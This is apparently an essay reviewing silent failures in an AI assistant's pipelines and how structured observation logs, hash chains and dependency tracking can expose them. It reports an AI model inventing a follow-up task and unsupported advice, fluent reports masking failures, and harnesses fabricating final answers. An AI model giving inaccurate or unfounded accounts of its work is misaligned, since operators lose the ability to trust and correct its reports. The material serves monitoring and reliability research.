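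Every sensor worked in this case. The background information wasn't labelled with its source or its relation to the digest, so the model supplied a connection. Wu then labelled each source with its credibility and gave the models stricter instructions. Certain kinds of unsupported claim became 53% to 92% less common in a related job, though the study doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the instructions.

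Missing labels caused another odd reply. The system had saved an automatic alert in the chat history as an ordinary message from the assistant. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task about the alert. It then told the user to give cron, the program that starts scheduled jobs, full access to the Mac's disk.

This advice had no basis in the conversation, but weeks later Wu discovered that missing disk access was causing a problem elsewhere. A confabulated claim can be partly right, so a correct answer doesn't show that the agent had evidence for it.

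### Sixty days without a backup

Backups to an external drive failed for 60 days with the error "operation not permitted". Wu and Claude tested six incorrect explanations, including the disk's format, file ownership and a loose connection. The backups failed because macOS, by default, denies full disk access to programs that cron starts.

The investigation took so long partly because the same restriction applied to the diagnostic tools. macOS blocked them from listing open files, access rules or disk snapshots, so they returned nothing. The software collecting the results recorded this as "normal/empty", so the blocked check for open files suggested that no other program was using the disk.

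So a refused request had been recorded as if there were nothing to find, and this false reassurance became part of the evidence used to find the original fault. The cause finally turned up in the operating system's log, which had recorded the denials. Wu changed the tools to save error messages separately and to mark blocked requests as "sandbox_denied".

Even when an error reaches a person, its details may have been lost in handoffs, as can happen with conflicting observations. On two consecutive evenings, the digest failed with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The main model provider was unavailable, and other jobs had already used up the backup provider's free quota that day. The provider's reply included this information, but three pieces of software in a row shortened the message, and the final alert contained nothing Wu could act on.

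### Triggers, amplifiers and concealers

Wu divides the causes of nearly every incident into three parts. The trigger is the event that starts the failure, the amplifier is the design flaw that spreads it, and the concealer is whatever hides it. For two of the incidents, the parts look like this:

| Incident | Trigger | Amplifier | Concealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "Hugging Face platform crisis" | A malformed character | Error messages saved as data | A fluent report in the usual format |
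| New validation code that never ran | A missing import | A tool that made the same mistake in eight scripts | A guard that skipped the failing code |

In the second incident, an automatic tool added code to eight scripts but left out an import line that the code needed. The new code failed in all eight, but a guard designed to keep the jobs running skipped the failing code each time, and every test passed. Wu had fixed the same kind of mistake in one script two days earlier.

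This analysis helps an operator decide what to repair. New triggers will keep appearing, because the web will always contain more malformed characters. Amplifiers and concealers are part of the system's design, so the operator can remove them. According to Wu, every failure that recurred came back after a repair that addressed only the trigger. Wu assigned these labels after the outcomes were known, and another engineer might divide the causes differently, but it is still sensible to repair more than the trigger.

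The failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days, and complicated code was not the reason. The 13-hour failure began when the agent wrote "task complete" as a note in a file named HEARTBEAT.md. The surrounding software treated any text in that file as an instruction to reply with a short acknowledgement code. Another component removed this code from outgoing messages, so the user received no replies. Each component worked as its designer had intended, but no test covered the combination.

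### Who noticed, and what the checks prevented

A person reading the assistant's output noticed about 70% of the failures, typically because a digest seemed shallow or the previous day's analysis had never arrived. The system's software tests and its governance checks, which test whether it follows its own rules, showed no problem during most of the incidents. By the end of the study, there were 4,286 software tests and 827 governance checks.

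The 70% shows that a person can still find many failures after extensive automatic testing, but not that a person is a better detector than 4,286 tests. If a test catches a fault before it causes harm, the fault never becomes a silent incident, so the study counts only what the tests missed. The figure is also an estimate, and Wu may be an unusually attentive reader.

Some independent evidence suggests that automatic monitoring works less well for AI services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Almost half of the AI services were in development or preview, which probably explains part of the gap. These incidents also include ordinary outages and slow responses, so the 38.3% isn't directly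 comparable with Wu's 70%.

Monitoring failures are not new either. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes cloud systems whose failure detectors miss problems that affect the applications running on them. An affected application may slow down or stop, but Wu's assistant sometimes kept producing its usual reports, so somebody had to read them closely to notice a failure. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that human review was already the most common way of evaluating agents, especially deployed ones.

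Midway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the existing checks could not have prevented any of them, although they could have given a partial warning in two. Twelve of the incidents involved a kind of problem that no check had ever covered. Wu added new checks after the incidents and judged that, in 13 of the 15 cases, these would block at least half of the problem from recurring.

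The 0 out of 15 has the same selection problem as the 70%, because a failure that the checks had prevented would not be on the list. The 13 out of 15 is a judgement about the new checks, not a count of failures they stopped. Wu found no recurrences of problems once a general rule against them had been turned into an automatic scan of the whole codebase, but a few weeks is a short time to look for them. The results support the modest conclusion that checks written after a failure mostly guard against similar failures.

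### The 67 checks that tested nothing

For months, 67 of the governance checks passed without ever testing anything. The program that ran the checks looked for each one's code in a particular field of a file, but the code for these 67 was in a field with a different name. The program ran an empty string instead and recorded a pass, because an empty string has no instructions that could fail.

Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, calls this a "vacuous pass", meaning that a verifier accepts something without making the comparison it was supposed to make. Hill took a program that verifies evidence for claims about AI agents and disabled, one at a time, the 112 statements that allow it to reject bad evidence. For 75 of them, every test still passed. Hill also wrote the program, so this is another result from one system measured by its author.

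The problem predates AI agents. *RTj* (Martinez, Etien and colleagues, 2019) searched 67 popular Java projects and found 427 passing tests containing a check that never ran. One of these tests was written to check every item in a list that was always empty.

After writing a new check, Wu deliberately introduces the fault it should detect, confirms that the check raises an alarm, and then removes the fault. One new check raised no alarm, and while looking for the reason, Wu found the other 67 empty checks.

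Software engineers have long broken their own systems deliberately. Netflix's Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours, which encourages engineers to build services that survive the loss. Mutation testing makes small changes to a program to check whether its tests detect them. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) analysed almost 15 million such changes at Google. Developers who saw the changes their tests had missed later wrote more and better tests. The planted faults were also related to real ones, so tests written to catch them could have helped prevent serious bugs.

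A test of an alert has to introduce the fault in a realistic way. One of Wu's alerts was supposed to report that no language model was available, but it searched a log for a phrase that the monitored program had never written. The alert passed its test because the test itself supplied the phrase.

An engineer could test the vaccine store's check for a stuck probe by writing 24 copies of 4.1 °C into the log. This would test the calculation but not whether real readings reach it. Sending the same values from a test probe through the gateway would test the whole route. A second trial with normal, varying readings should raise no alarm. The log also needs to mark the planted readings as tests, or the agent may later treat them as evidence about the refrigerator. Wu's system had this problem for about two months because tests of one component kept adding invented failures to its real history.

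### A program that reads the output

That component was the automatic observer, which Wu built to take over some of the human reader's work. It starts with five fixed rules that check for known warning signs, such as error text or repeated boilerplate in a report. If a rule finds one, a language model reviews it and must quote the exact words that support its verdict. The system discards any verdict without a supporting quotation.

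By then Wu had 24 incidents to learn from, but 16 of them were outside the observer's view. A failed backup, for example, leaves no misleading text in a report. Wu tested the fixed rules on reports from the remaining kinds of failure and then ran the whole observer on the live system:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Known kinds of misleading report | Flagged 6 of 6 |
| Sound reports | Flagged 0 of 4 |
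| New kinds of misleading report | Flagged 0 of 4 |
| 26-day trial in which alarms had no effect | No alarms |
| 12 days of live use | No alarms |
| 56 further daily records, up to 5 October | No alarms |

It is unsurprising that the rules caught all 6 reports, because Wu had designed them from those incidents. When Wu disabled the rule responsible for each detection, the report went unnoticed, so each detection depended on its rule. The new reports included an invented conference acceptance, which contains no error text for a rule to find. A language model might recognise such a claim as unsupported, but it reviews only what the rules pass on, and it was never called during the 12 live days.

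A quiet period can mean that there was nothing to catch or that the observer couldn't catch what was there. Wu had decided in advance not to describe a quiet period as a success, and therefore reported no accuracy figure for live use. Fixing the rules of the analysis beforehand also helped Wu find a fault while checking that the observer was ready to go live. Its switch was not connected, which would have left it in trial mode.

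The later silence is easier to interpret, because Wu did find misleading text that the observer had missed. On 18 August, Wu read a nightly report that used a nonexistent credibility rating and gave a social-media post the rating meant for established industry practice. Wu added a sixth rule in response the same day. Another rule followed ten days later, after Wu read a report that took nearly all its citations from a single month. The first attempted fix had merely moved the bias from one end of the archive to the other. It had passed 22 tests, but none of them checked which months the reader would see.

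The observer had ten silent failures of its own by the end of the planned study period. For five days it scanned only three disabled jobs and logged each run as successful. Another time, it read the first 2,000 characters of an intact document, saw that its excerpt ended mid-word, and reported that the document was cut off. It treated a partial observation as the whole, much as an agent does when it adds up half the rows of a file. Human investigation and code reviews exposed most of these failures, although a remark in the observer's own output provided the first clue to one.

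The observer could not have caught the longest failure. Two jobs had been saving notes with a command that the storage program didn't support. The program discarded the content, saved a note containing only a stray command option, and reported success. It created 327 of these notes, which entered the search index, the weekly review and the nightly synthesis. Wu found them on 28 September while checking something else, because a count that should have been positive was zero.

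The two jobs had been doing this for about five months, so they had probably started before the June study appeared. The study's 22 incidents could not include this one, because nobody had noticed it yet.

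## What should an observation log record, and how well does keeping one work?

Each success message in Wu's assistant accurately reported what the storage program returned, but nothing checked whether the saved notes matched what the jobs had sent. An observation log helps only if it keeps enough detail to make that check.

### The fields

| Field | Contents | What it helps expose |
|---|---|---|
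| Request | The query exactly as the harness sent it | Ignored filters and wrong questions |
| Source and health | The sensor and its latest test results | Stuck or drifting probes |
| Time measured, time received | When the sensor took the reading and when it arrived | Old data that look new |
| Status | OK, refused, timed out or incomplete | Failures that look like empty results |
| Raw value | The reply before anyone rewords it | Values lost or changed in a summary |
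| Coverage | Items received out of items expected | Missing data |
| Parents | Records that this one copies or uses | Double counting |
| Source family | The original observations at the end of the parent links | Double counting over several steps |
| Conflicts | Records that disagree with this one | Smoothed-over disagreement |

Each conclusion gets its own record, with a "rests on" field that lists the observations behind it. This field helps expose confabulation. Suppose the gateway was down at 03:00 on day 20, but the agent writes that probe B read 4.6 °C at that time. The agent has no record of that reading to list in the field, so the harness can reject the claim.

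The request field should hold both the user's own words and the query as sent by the last software the harness controls, so that someone can compare the two.

A conflict is usually discovered only when a second reading arrives. The harness can show a link to the conflict record whenever someone opens either reading, which leaves the older record unedited.

If a reply is very large, the harness can keep it in a separate file and record the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. The hash shows whether the file has changed, but nobody can rebuild a lost file from it, so the hash can replace the raw value only while the file still exists.

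### Three records from the vaccine store

The first two records come from day 12, when probe A was stuck, and the third from day 20, after the gateway's outage.

| Field | 12-14-A | 12-14-C | 20-06-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Current temperature, °C | Current mean, °C | Probes A and B, 02:00 to 04:00 |
| Source | Probe A | Gateway | Gateway |
| Health | Identical-readings check failed, day 11, 13:00 | Running since day 1 | Restarted day 20, 04:52 |
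| Measured | Day 12, 14:00:00 | Day 12, 14:00:00 | No measurement |
| Received | Day 12, 14:00:02 | Day 12, 14:00:03 | Day 20, 06:00:01 |
| Status | OK | OK | Incomplete |
| Raw value | 4.1 | 6.7 | Empty list |
| Coverage | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 inputs | 0 of 6 |
| Parents | None | 12-14-A, 12-14-B | None |
| Source family | Its own | Those of 12-14-A and 12-14-B | Its own |
| Conflicts | 12-14-B | None | None |

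A program that only compared raw values with the limits of 2 and 8 °C would raise no alarm about any of these records. Other checks would:

| Check | Fields it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Has the probe returned 24 identical readings? | Source, time, raw value | 12-14-A fails |
| Do the two probes differ by more than 1.0 °C? | Source, time, raw value | 12-14-A and 12-14-B conflict |
| Did all the expected readings arrive? | Request, coverage | 20-06-G fails |
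| Did the reading take over five minutes to arrive? | Both times | The two readings from day 12 pass |
| Does the value depend on a record that failed? | Parents | 12-14-C fails |
| Does each conclusion still have valid support? | Rests on | "Store normal" loses its support |

The last two checks have to run again whenever another check fails, because nothing is wrong with 12-14-C until a person or a check finds a fault in probe A. All six checks are ordinary code and need no language model. Someone does have to choose the thresholds and specify how many readings to expect, which is much easier for a thermometer than for a web search.

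### Why the harness should write the raw part

If the model writes the record, it may round 9.3 to "about 9", leave out a reading that seems unimportant or describe a call that never happened. The harness receives each tool's reply before the model does, so it can save the raw value instead.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system built this way. The model requests a tool call, and the surrounding software runs it and creates a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and hashes of the request and the reply. The software signs the receipt with a key that the model cannot access, so a claim that cites a nonexistent receipt is easy to catch. But in the published format, the signature doesn't cover the number of results, so a harness that uses this number to look for gaps should recount the results from a stored reply.

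The model should still write its own conclusions and reasons, in records that nobody could mistake for observations.

A harness can also be wrong. In one collection of failed runs, the harness printed final answers that no agent had produced. *Hearsay* (2026) therefore puts a separate program between the harness and the model to log every request and reply. Comparing this outside log with the harness's record reveals omissions, which appear only in the outside log, and fabrications or alterations, which appear only in the harness's record. The researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the outside log exposed all 28, while a tamper-evident version of the harness's own log exposed none.

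The service that receives a request can also keep the second record. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service sign a receipt for what it observed and publish it encrypted, so that the agent's owner doesn't have to trust the agent or its operator. In the vaccine store, the gateway could keep a list of every reading it sent. Comparing this list with the log once a day would show whether the harness had dropped any readings.

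### What a hash chain can show

An append-only log lets software add rows but not change or delete them. Many designs also link the rows in a hash chain, so that a later change becomes visible. If rₖ is the content of row k and H is the hash function, the hash stored with row k is:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ rₖ)

The sign ‖ means the two pieces of text are joined. If somebody changes probe B's reading on day 12 from 9.3 to 6.3, the hashes of that row and every later row no longer match. But someone who controls the whole file can recalculate them all. Deleting the newest rows doesn't break the chain either, because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. The usual remedy is to regularly give another party the latest hash and the number of rows.

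| What happened | Chain alone | Chain, with the latest hash and row count held elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edited an old row and nothing else | Detected | Detected |
| Someone edited an old row and recalculated the rest | Missed | Detected |
| Someone deleted the newest rows | Missed | Detected |
| An observation never entered the log | Missed | Missed |
| The log faithfully stored a false reading | Missed | Missed |

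The outside copy protects only the rows that existed when the other party received it. Its value also depends on who holds it. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a hash printed in the operator's own terminal as a weak safeguard, and says a hash is a much better one if it's countersigned by a service the agent can't reach.

Zhao proves that no examination of a self-kept log can rule out missing entries. Suppose one agent sends three emails and logs all three, while another sends four and logs the same three. The two logs are identical, so any test of them will give the same result. We can tell the agents apart only by using a record that neither the agent nor its operator controls, such as the mail server's. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from the goals of its tamper-evident log.

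The law is unlikely to determine what a log must contain. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. But Zhao notes that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### How a retraction should spread

When a check fails, the agent usually learns of a problem with a sensor, but the conclusions that depend on that sensor may not mention it. For example, the notice "probe A is stuck" shares no words with the conclusion "store normal on day 12", so an agent that searches its memory for the store's condition will probably find the old conclusion without the notice.

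*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm this does. In its simulated chat histories, an agent checks items such as software packages and publishes them on request. A package passes only if everything it depends on passes too. In one history, a package passes in session 1. In session 23 the user mentions that a signing key has been revoked, and in session 29 asks the agent to publish the package. The package depends on that key through a chain of other software, so it should no longer pass.

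When its memory stored separate facts, the agent published 62% of the items whose fault lay earlier in the chain. When its prompt contained nothing about the fault and it didn't check again, it published 645 of 657 items.

The Tether system adds one field to the record of each check, "derived_from", which lists the exact versions the result depends on. Before the agent reads its memory, ordinary code follows these links through the whole store. If anything a result depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed or has a newer version, the code changes the result from "passed" to "not established", and the agent has to check the item again.

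| Memory | Faulty items published, fault further up the chain | Checks per request |
|---|---|---|
| None (the agent checks everything) | 0% | 4.05 |
| Separate facts | 61.9% | 1.08 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 2.54 |

Cancelling every earlier result after any fault was as safe as Tether but took 32% more checks. Another version gave the agent the linked records and left the reasoning to it. That version published 2.6% of the faulty items and used more tokens, so the harness should follow the links itself.

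Tether works this well only if the memory records the links between items. In the main test, the user stated each dependency in the same message that asked for the check, and the model writing the memory recorded almost all of them. When the dependencies came up in a different session, the share of faulty items the agent published rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. The agent published 1 of 370 faulty items when the chain of links was complete and 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

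How well Tether works also depends on the model that writes the links. Tether cut the rate from 20% to 0.6% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but only from 78% to 30% with the weaker Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

The value "not established" is important because learning that probe A was stuck means only that its readings can't be relied on as evidence that the store stayed cool enough. It doesn't show that the store was too warm. The old conclusion is still useful as history, because it explains why nobody moved the vaccines on day 12. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, therefore give each memory one of four states: active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded. A memory keeps its text in all four states.

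The idea of withdrawing a conclusion when its reasons fail is older than language models. *PACMI* traces it to the truth maintenance systems that Doyle described in 1979 and de Kleer extended in 1986. De Kleer's version stores every set of assumptions that is enough to support a belief. This helps when a conclusion has more than one source of support. If a technician's inspection and a probe reading each show that the door was shut, losing the probe reading should weaken the conclusion without removing it. Tether would withdraw the conclusion anyway, which would require one more check.

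The evidence is weaker for PACMI than for Tether. Switching off the spread of retractions raised wrong answers from 3 to 11 out of 300, but the difference was not statistically significant. The benchmark also supplied the correct links, so this experiment didn't test whether a model could find them.

Ordinary memory systems rarely update facts that depend on something that has changed. *MEME* (2026) tested several with their default settings, and none did this reliably. Most had stored both the dependency rule and the change, but didn't retrieve the change or didn't use it.

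### What existing logs leave out

No widely used design has all the fields above. *AgentTrace* rightly has software write the log. The software wraps the agent's functions and adds a record when each call starts and another when it ends. Every record has an identifier, a precise time and a link to the run it belongs to. However, AgentTrace stores summaries of the arguments and results, with details such as the result's type and how long the call took. The log might therefore omit probe B's 9.3, depending on how the software summarises it.

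In Scarab's *Observation Logs*, the agent writes the entries. The documentation's example gives the action as "searched_web" and the result as "Found 5 results about renewable energy", but omits the search terms and the five results. A hash chain protects this sentence from later changes, but the sentence is still the agent's description of an observation. Scarab has a separate audit trail, written by a background program, but it covers security events. An entry in the observation log is closer to the vaccine agent's diary than to a record of probe B.

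*PROV-AGENT* (2025) covers parent links best. It extends PROV, a W3C standard for describing where data came from, to include agents' prompts, responses and decisions. PROV can record that the gateway calculated C from the readings of A and B, which is the link needed to prevent double counting.

*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents an evidence state for agents that read scientific papers. This is a structured file, kept outside the model's context, that stores each relevant fact with a link to the paper and a label for whether the fact supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. The file keeps supporting and refuting facts side by side, so disagreements are easy to find. But a small language model extracts the facts, and if it misreads a paper, the mistake enters the file with a valid link to that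 paper.

Wang and colleagues compare 16 logging designs in their November 2026 survey of agent logging and find similar gaps. Most designs record calls to models and tools in detail, but fewer preserve the links between one agent's message and another agent's action. Few record the agent's stated reasons or its permissions. Most collect information from inside the agent's own software, and only a few combine this with observation from outside.

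The survey's ten criteria cover inputs, results, timing, reasoning and permissions. None covers whether a log records the health of a source, how much of the expected data arrived or which observations conflict, probably because most of these logs are meant for debugging.

### Does a structured record improve an agent's results?

Controlled tests of observation logs are rare. Nine come reasonably close, including those of Tether, PACMI and StateFuse, a memory that kept conflicting values. None of the nine used a record with all the fields above or had an agent monitor a physical sensor. In eight, the researchers were testing their own design.

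Ai and colleagues had agents judge whether the scientific literature supports a claim, such as that one protein activates another. *Omni-Decision* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on questions that required evidence from videos, recordings and web pages. The agent keeps a ledger of what it still needs to find, what it has confirmed and which observations conflict. It normally can't answer until the conflicts are resolved.

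*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents lessons from past tasks in simulated homes, shops and apps, and linked each lesson to the full record of the run it came from. *LabBook* (2026) had a model improve programs for optimisation problems over 30 rounds, using compact notes and a searchable log of every earlier experiment.

| Test | With the structured record | Comparison |
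|---|---|---|
| Ai and colleagues: correct judgements | 77% | 60% with papers only in the context; 63% with extracted facts only in the context |
| Ma and colleagues: correct answers | 81.4% | 68.3% with a running summary; 60.3% with the raw history |
| Lee and colleagues: average score | 90.2 | 87.0 with the same lessons but no links |
| *LabBook*: score on a geometry problem | 0.945 | 0.633 with notes but no log; 0.889 with the full history in the prompt |

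The first two gains are large, but it is hard to say how much the record itself contributed. Ma and colleagues pair the ledger with a second model role that checks each observation and with rules for when to stop, and the comparison removed several of these parts together. The ledger keeps only what the checking step accepts, and the agent sees each raw observation just once. This keeps the prompt short, but the planning model can't go back to an observation that the checking step wrongly rejected.

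Ai and colleagues tested 200 claims, 40 from each of five databases. Most of the gain came from the two databases on atomic nuclei and planets, where agents without the evidence state often declined to judge. On claims about gene regulation, the agent with extracted facts but no evidence state scored 88%, against 85% for the agent with the evidence state. In another test, a model given only the stored facts in a single prompt was right 77% of the time, compared with 70% when given the full text of the same papers. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a short list of relevant facts.

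Lee and colleagues' comparison is closer to the question, because both agents had the same lessons. On tasks that the agent usually solved without any memory, the failure rate was 6.5% without the links and 4.5% with them. But the agent with links also had instructions on when to check them, and it did better even in runs where it never opened an old record. The instructions may have made it more careful about which lessons it followed.

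Two further tests show that agents can do worse without the original records. *Context as an Environment* (2026) replaced an agent's event log with summaries and discarded the originals. The agent's score fell to 19.9, the largest drop from any change the researchers made, and was near zero when an answer depended on an exact value. In *ACED-Bench* (2026), agents that had only the latest result and their own notes did worse than agents with the full history. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on one set of tasks was 41% with notes and 56% with the history, although two other models did equally well either way.

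These results favour keeping the original observations and giving the agent a compact way to access them. They don't show how much each log field contributes. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the complete chain from an observation to the conclusion it supports.

### Storage, tokens and privacy

A year of readings from the vaccine store takes up about 26 megabytes, even at a generous 1,000 bytes per record. Other agents produce far more data. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) used a chemistry simulator whose reports reach 846,800 characters, and an agent that saved 1,000 reports of that length a day would fill about 300 gigabytes a year.

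Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026), in *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks*, suggest deciding in advance which records each service needs for recovery and accountability, and saving more detail when the risk rises. They haven't tested the design. It is weak against silent errors, because nobody knows at the time that the risk has risen. The vaccine store should keep every reading at least until the last vial it covers has been used or thrown away, but it could delete the agent's routine status messages much sooner.

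A saved record uses the model's context only when the agent reads it, so the amount used depends on how often the agent consults the log. Lee and colleagues' agent cost 1.17 times as much per task as the agent without links. In *LabBook*, putting the entire history in the prompt cost more than twice as much as searching the log and gave worse results overall.

Privacy is a more serious objection, because a complete log of an assistant's observations may contain somebody's emails and medical results. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents by default and can reveal single events. *Mandato* (2026) stores hashes in place of sensitive values, which lets someone prove later what a value was even though the log doesn't contain it.

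A plain hash does little to hide a value when there are few possible values. A temperature between 2.0 and 8.0 °C, recorded to a tenth of a degree, has only 61 possible values, so anyone could hash all 61 and look for the match. Adding a long random number to each value before hashing prevents this, as long as the number stays secret.

Deletion is harder because removing a message after a user withdraws permission to use it leaves the summaries and conclusions that the agent built on it. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) recommends that users be able to correct and delete dependency links as well as memories. The "rests on" links help identify what else to remove, but *MemShift* (2026) found that a list of what the agent read only approximates what a conclusion depended on. An append-only log can still allow deletion if it keeps personal contents in a separate file.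 The operator can then erase the file but leave its hash, which keeps the chain valid.

### Records that nobody opens

Agents in failed runs often had contradicting evidence and didn't use it, and evidence recorded in a log could easily go unused too. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) shows this happening with agents that could move material out of their context into an archive and fetch it back. When the agents could see an overview of the archive, they stored material 69 times and fetched it 105 times, but without the overview they stored material 255 times and fetched it only 57 times.

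*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* found a similar problem with reports saved to a file. Some agents ran the simulator and then answered without reading its report. Telling the agents that the report was the authoritative source stopped this, and GPT-5.2 became as accurate as when the report was in its prompt.

Lee and colleagues' agent opened an old record in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. Opening records selectively may be a sensible use of the agent's time, but it would be a poor way to catch a stuck probe, because the agent would have no reason to look. The important checks should therefore run on every record, whether or not the agent opens it.

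### Wrong links and false readings

The harness can reliably record which earlier entries a new entry came from when it does the copying or calculating itself. But only the model can report which readings it based a conclusion on, and its report may be wrong. Linking a conclusion to its evidence also doesn't make the conclusion correct. Lee and colleagues' agent still followed some bad lessons even though it could have checked them against the original run.

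Missing links do more harm than unnecessary ones. When Wang and colleagues randomly removed 10% of Tether's links, the agent published 10.5% of the faulty items further up the chain, compared with 0.3% when the links were intact. Adding false links only led to more checks, as long as the agent was free to make them. So when it's unclear whether a conclusion depends on a reading, the model should include the link.

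The harness can also save a list of everything that was in the prompt when the model wrote the conclusion. The list will usually include more than the conclusion depends on, because the model ignores much of what it reads. If probe A fails, the harness could withdraw the conclusions that the model linked to it and flag for review any others whose prompts included its readings. *TRACE* (2026) similarly uses two steps. The first proposes a broad set of possible dependencies, and the second compares the original observations before withdrawing anything. Both steps rely on a model, so they will still miss some dependencies.

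False readings limit what any log can do. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, about three-quarters of the 67 failures that remained when the agent used the ledger began when it misperceived a recording or couldn't find the right source. Better records of the same observations would not have prevented those failures. They also wouldn't help if probes A and B drifted downwards by the same amount, because the records would pass all six checks.
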